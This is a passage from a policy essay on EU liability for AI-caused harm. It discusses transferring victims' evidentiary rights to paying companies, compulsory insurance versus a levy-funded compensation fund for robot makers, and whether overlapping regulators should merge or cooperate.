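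Lawmakers could partly remedy this by giving the company that has paid the victim the same rights to evidence, and the same presumptions, that the victim had. In the earlier example, doubling the robot maker's 30% chance of proving that the model was defective would raise the provider's expected share of the harm from 12% to 24%, enough to justify the provider's most valuable fix. This change would cost the public almost nothing and would help even if lawmakers never named a single responsible party.

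### Compulsory insurance or a compensation fund

When the robot maker is bankrupt and the worker cannot prove that the model was defective, the worker will be compensated only if someone else pays. Car insurance offers a precedent, since EU countries require drivers to carry it and each has a body that compensates people hit by uninsured cars.

In 2022, the Commission considered combining strict liability with compulsory insurance for some AI uses. Consumer groups and academics were strongly in favour, but most businesses that responded thought strict liability was disproportionate. The Commission chose to make proof easier first and review the stronger option five years after national laws were due, but the withdrawal of the proposal cancelled that review too.

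In Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive*, Kai Zenner, who advises Voss, plays down the burden by citing a Commission figure that 85% of products and services sold in the EU already carry insurance. That was a fair point about a law that only made claims easier, but it is less reassuring about compulsory insurance now that insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. If the law requires insurance that nobody sells, small robot makers will have to leave the market.

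A fund avoids this problem because it does not depend on insurers being willing to provide cover. Suppose 1,000 robot makers cause ten accidents a year, each costing €200,000, and one robot maker in ten cannot pay. The fund would face one unpaid claim a year, which a levy of €200 per company would cover. But if a bad update caused an accident at every company in the same year, unpaid claims would come to at least €20 million, and the fund would need a state guarantee or a much larger reserve.

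Careful companies can also object that a flat levy makes them pay for careless ones. The fund could charge less to robot makers that have independent checks on their plans, and it could take over victims' claims against the model provider. Unlike one injured worker, it would deal with many accidents involving the same model and could afford the experts needed to prove a pattern. Hilbert draws similar remedies from environmental, vaccine and financial regulation. In the American vaccine programme, for instance, a small tax on each dose funds payments to people with recognised injuries, who do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

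### Should regulators merge or cooperate?

Companies complain that overlapping authorities make them waste money they could spend on making products safer. If a robot maker has €50,000 a year for safety and spends €15,000 of it rewriting one risk assessment for a second authority, it has €35,000 left for tests. The complaint is justified when both authorities want the same facts, but not when the second asks about something the first ignored, such as how a model behaves after an update.

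The machinery amendment shows the opposite danger, that simplifying rules can remove useful duties. CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules* reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz supported easing the AI Act for industrial products, while lawmakers from his Social Democratic coalition partner urged German MEPs to resist. Machine builders ended up with fewer laws to consult, but model suppliers no longer had a duty to help them. Supporters of simpler rules can rightly answer that careless drafting caused this, not simplification itself. This suggests that in future mergers, lawmakers should list every existing duty and repeal none until its replacement applies.

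Fully merging the authorities would also remove a possible backup and would take years, during which officials would be reorganising departments instead of inspecting products.

Cooperation can start sooner and with smaller changes. Lawmakers could let machinery authorities obtain information about a model through the AI Office, as authorities for other high-risk systems can. They could also require national authorities to pool their reports and group them by underlying model. Authorities would then be able to see when fifty minor complaints about fifty recruitment tools stem from one problem with the model those tools share.

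Buzbee pointed out that an official gains little from solving a problem that belongs partly to someone else, so a general duty to cooperate is easy to ignore. Deadlines, such as the 30 days the AI Office has to answer an authority's request for information about a model, are harder to ignore. An office would also need enough staff to answer fully in that time, since it could otherwise meet the deadline with an incomplete file.
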